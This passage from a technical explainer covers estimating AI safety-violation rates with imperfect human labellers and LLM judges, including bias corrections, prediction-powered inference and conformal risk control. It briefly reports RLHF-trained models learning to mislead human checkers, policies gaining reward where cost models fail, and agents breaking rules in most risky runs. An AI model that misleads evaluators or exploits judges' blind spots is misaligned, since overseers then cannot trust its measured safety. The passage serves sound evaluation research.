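Here the formula gives 0.0075 / 0.75 = 1%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' responses.

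The correction removes the bias but makes the margin of error much wider. Suppose engineers estimate f from 1,000 safe examples and m from 100 violations, then label 3,000 of the candidate's responses. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for perfect labels. Most of the uncertainty comes from f. If engineers estimate the false-alarm rate as 6% instead of 5%, the corrected violation rate is negative.

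Estimating f and m requires a more reliable reference, such as slow expert review, but the experts could instead label the candidate's responses directly. Lee and colleagues work out which use of the same number of expert labels gives a more precise estimate. If the true rate is 1% and the cheaper labeller is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses, then by their formula it must be right about 99% of the time for the correction to be more precise than direct expert labelling, even with unlimited cheap labels. Of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, none was accurate enough, although one was on an easier benchmark.

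### Error rates that change with the policy

Suppose the 20% miss rate comes from an old policy's outputs, and the new policy's violations are harder to spot. If people miss 60% of them, the same reading of 5.75% means

0.0075 / (1 − 0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 2.1%,

which is more than twice the reported rate. Training could well cause such a change, because a cost model that learned from people is likely to share their blind spots, and the policy gains reward where the cost model fails.

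Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported such an effect. People had three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, people in one setting accepted 41% of the wrong answers before and 65% after. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The reward model never saw the passage, and the policy usually saw too little of it to find the answer. They fixed this in another of the question-answering settings and made other changes, including using a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they still consider the general risk plausible. The size of the effect in ordinary training therefore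 remains uncertain.

Engineers should measure the labellers' error rates on the new policy's outputs, including outputs that the labellers passed. This requires many expert reviews when violations are rare. At a true violation rate of 1%, experts have to review about 10,000 responses to find 100 violations. Those expert labels alone give the violation rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, without any correction.

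A test with no flags requires less information because the false-alarm rate does not matter, but engineers still need an upper limit on the miss rate, m, for this policy. If nobody flags any of 3,000 responses, the rate of flagged violations is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Dividing by 1 − m gives a bound on the true violation rate, which is 0.125% if m is 20% and 0.25% if m is 60%.

### AI judges have the same problem

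Many teams use a language model as the labeller. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of review comments make similar points. The paper measures GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs and assumes they hold for all 65,704.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when violations become more or less common, provided that the judge's error rates on safe and unsafe outputs stay the same. But those rates can depend on which model wrote the output. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured 1 − m − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge scored 0.67 and 0.64 on two models' mathematics answers, but 0.53 and 0.18 on their biology answers. Using the same error rates for different models could even produce a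 confident estimate that the better model was worse.

A low score also magnifies every other error, because the correction divides by the score. *PROBE* (2026) compares an AI judge with people on whether software agents broke their rules. The judge flagged 77% of 207 cases, while people flagged 20%. The judge had 121 false alarms and 4 misses, which gives a score of about 0.17. If it flagged 80% of another agent's cases instead of 77%, the corrected violation rate would rise from 20% to 39%. Omissions can be even harder to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge of AI-written clinical notes flagged 23.0% of notes with something missing and 21.9% of clean notes, so its flags carried almost no information about omissions.

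Changing the prompt can change a judge's error rates. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that unbalanced examples in the prompt can inflate the share of answers a judge accepts. It recommends balancing the examples and checking the judge against human judgments on each new kind of data.

When engineers know only a range for the error rates, they can report a range for the violation rate. If f is between 4% and 6% and m is between 20% and 60%, a measured rate of 5.75% is consistent with a true violation rate anywhere from 0 to 4.9%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits on the error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate.

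Removing a suspected bias without human labels is riskier. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting a judge's preference for longer summaries made it worse at finding the best ones, because people also gave longer summaries higher scores. Labels from another model are only a partial substitute for human ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the rest.

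### Combining many scores with few labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer another way to use an imperfect model. Engineers score a very large number of the candidate's outputs and obtain correct human labels for a small random sample. The estimate of the true rate is

(average of ĉ over all the scored outputs) + (average of c − ĉ over the labelled outputs).

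The second term measures the cost model's average error on the new policy's own outputs. Earlier bounds had to assume a limit on this error. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate ĉ is, provided that both sets of outputs come from the same distribution and ĉ is independent of the test labels.

If the number of scored outputs is very large, the variance of the estimate is close to the variance of c − ĉ divided by the number of human labels. The method therefore helps when the error c − ĉ varies less than the cost c, which is hard to achieve when violations are rare. For example, if the true violation rate is 1% and the judge misses 20% of violations and has a 5% false alarm rate, the error has about five times the variance of the true labels. The estimate then needs about five times as many human labels as one that ignores the judge to reach the same precision.

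*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the scores by a weight chosen to reduce the estimate's variance. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. In the example, the best weight saves about 10% of the human labels. With 0.5% false alarms instead of 5%, it saves about half. The estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

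Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A policy that is safe 99% of the time counts as 99% accurate here, so this limit applies to most judges of fairly safe policies. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) get more from the same budget by choosing among several judges for each case and asking for human labels more often where the chosen judges are uncertain.

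The usual confidence intervals for these methods rely on large-sample approximations. If neither the judge nor the people find a violation, the interval has zero width, as it did for the robot's 40 shifts without a violation. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions that avoid the approximation, but the binomial bound is simpler when a test finds no violations.

### Choosing a filter with conformal risk control

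A pass-or-fail test leaves engineers with nothing to release when the candidate fails. They could instead add a filter that blocks any response whose learned cost exceeds a threshold set using human labels. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for setting that threshold.

Suppose people label the candidate's responses to 1,000 prompts, and engineers want at most a 1% chance that the next response is both unsafe and released. For each threshold, they count the violations that the filter would let through. They then choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies

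(violations released + 1) / 1,001 ≤ 0.01,

which allows nine violations. The extra 1 treats the next response as a violation that gets through. The proof compares this threshold with one chosen using the next response's real label as well. If all 1,001 cases come from the same source in random order, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its average risk at that second threshold is at most 1%. The threshold that engineers actually use is at least as strict, and a stricter filter never releases more violations.

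This works with any cost model. If ĉ gives many violations the same low scores as safe responses, the rule sets a threshold that blocks nearly everything, so the error reduces usefulness instead of safety. But the 1% is an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a higher risk. For comparison, a separate test that found nine violations in 1,000 responses would give a 95% upper bound of about 1.6%.

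*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses the method to decide when a primary model should pass a case to a guardian model, without retraining either. The method does not directly apply to choosing a training penalty, because it assumes that stricter settings never increase the loss, and a stricter penalty can make some individual responses worse. Without that assumption, the risk can come close to the largest possible loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the assumption with a stability condition, which engineers would have to show that their training method meets.

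### Limits of a passed test

Random testing is a poor way to rule out rare, severe harms. Showing with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one response in a million takes about three million labeled responses with no harm found. A policy certified at 0.1% could still produce 100,000 violations in 100 million responses, and an insult and a death each count as one violation. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses instead of sampling at random, then add up the exact probabilities the model assigns to the ones they find. The sum is a lower bound on the harm rate, so it can prove that a policy exceeds a limit but not that it stays within one.

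The guarantee also holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Suppose a policy gives unsafe answers to 20% of prompts on one topic, which makes up 0.1% of the test prompts. The overall violation rate is 0.02%, so a test of 3,000 responses has a 55% chance of finding no violations. If the topic later grows to 5% of prompts, the violation rate becomes 1%, ten times the certified bound. HC-RLHF's guarantee has the same limitation, which its paper acknowledges, and so does conformal risk control.

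Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. An unsafe candidate has up to a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If engineers try 20 such candidates, each with fresh labels, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. They can keep the total at 5% by limiting the chance to 0.25% per test, which roughly doubles the labels needed for a clean test, from 3,000 to 6,000. But the bound no longer applies if they use a test's results to improve the next candidate, then test it on the same data.

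Some violations cannot be detected from the output alone. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies rules that depend on facts missing from the visible content. An email may look harmless unless the reader knows that its recipient has lost access to the attached file. In the paper's risky cases, agents broke the rules in 286 of 300 runs. Labellers without the missing facts would overlook nearly all such violations, and the correction fails when m is near 100%. They need other evidence, such as access records for the email or, for the robot in the dim corridor, reports from the people it hits.
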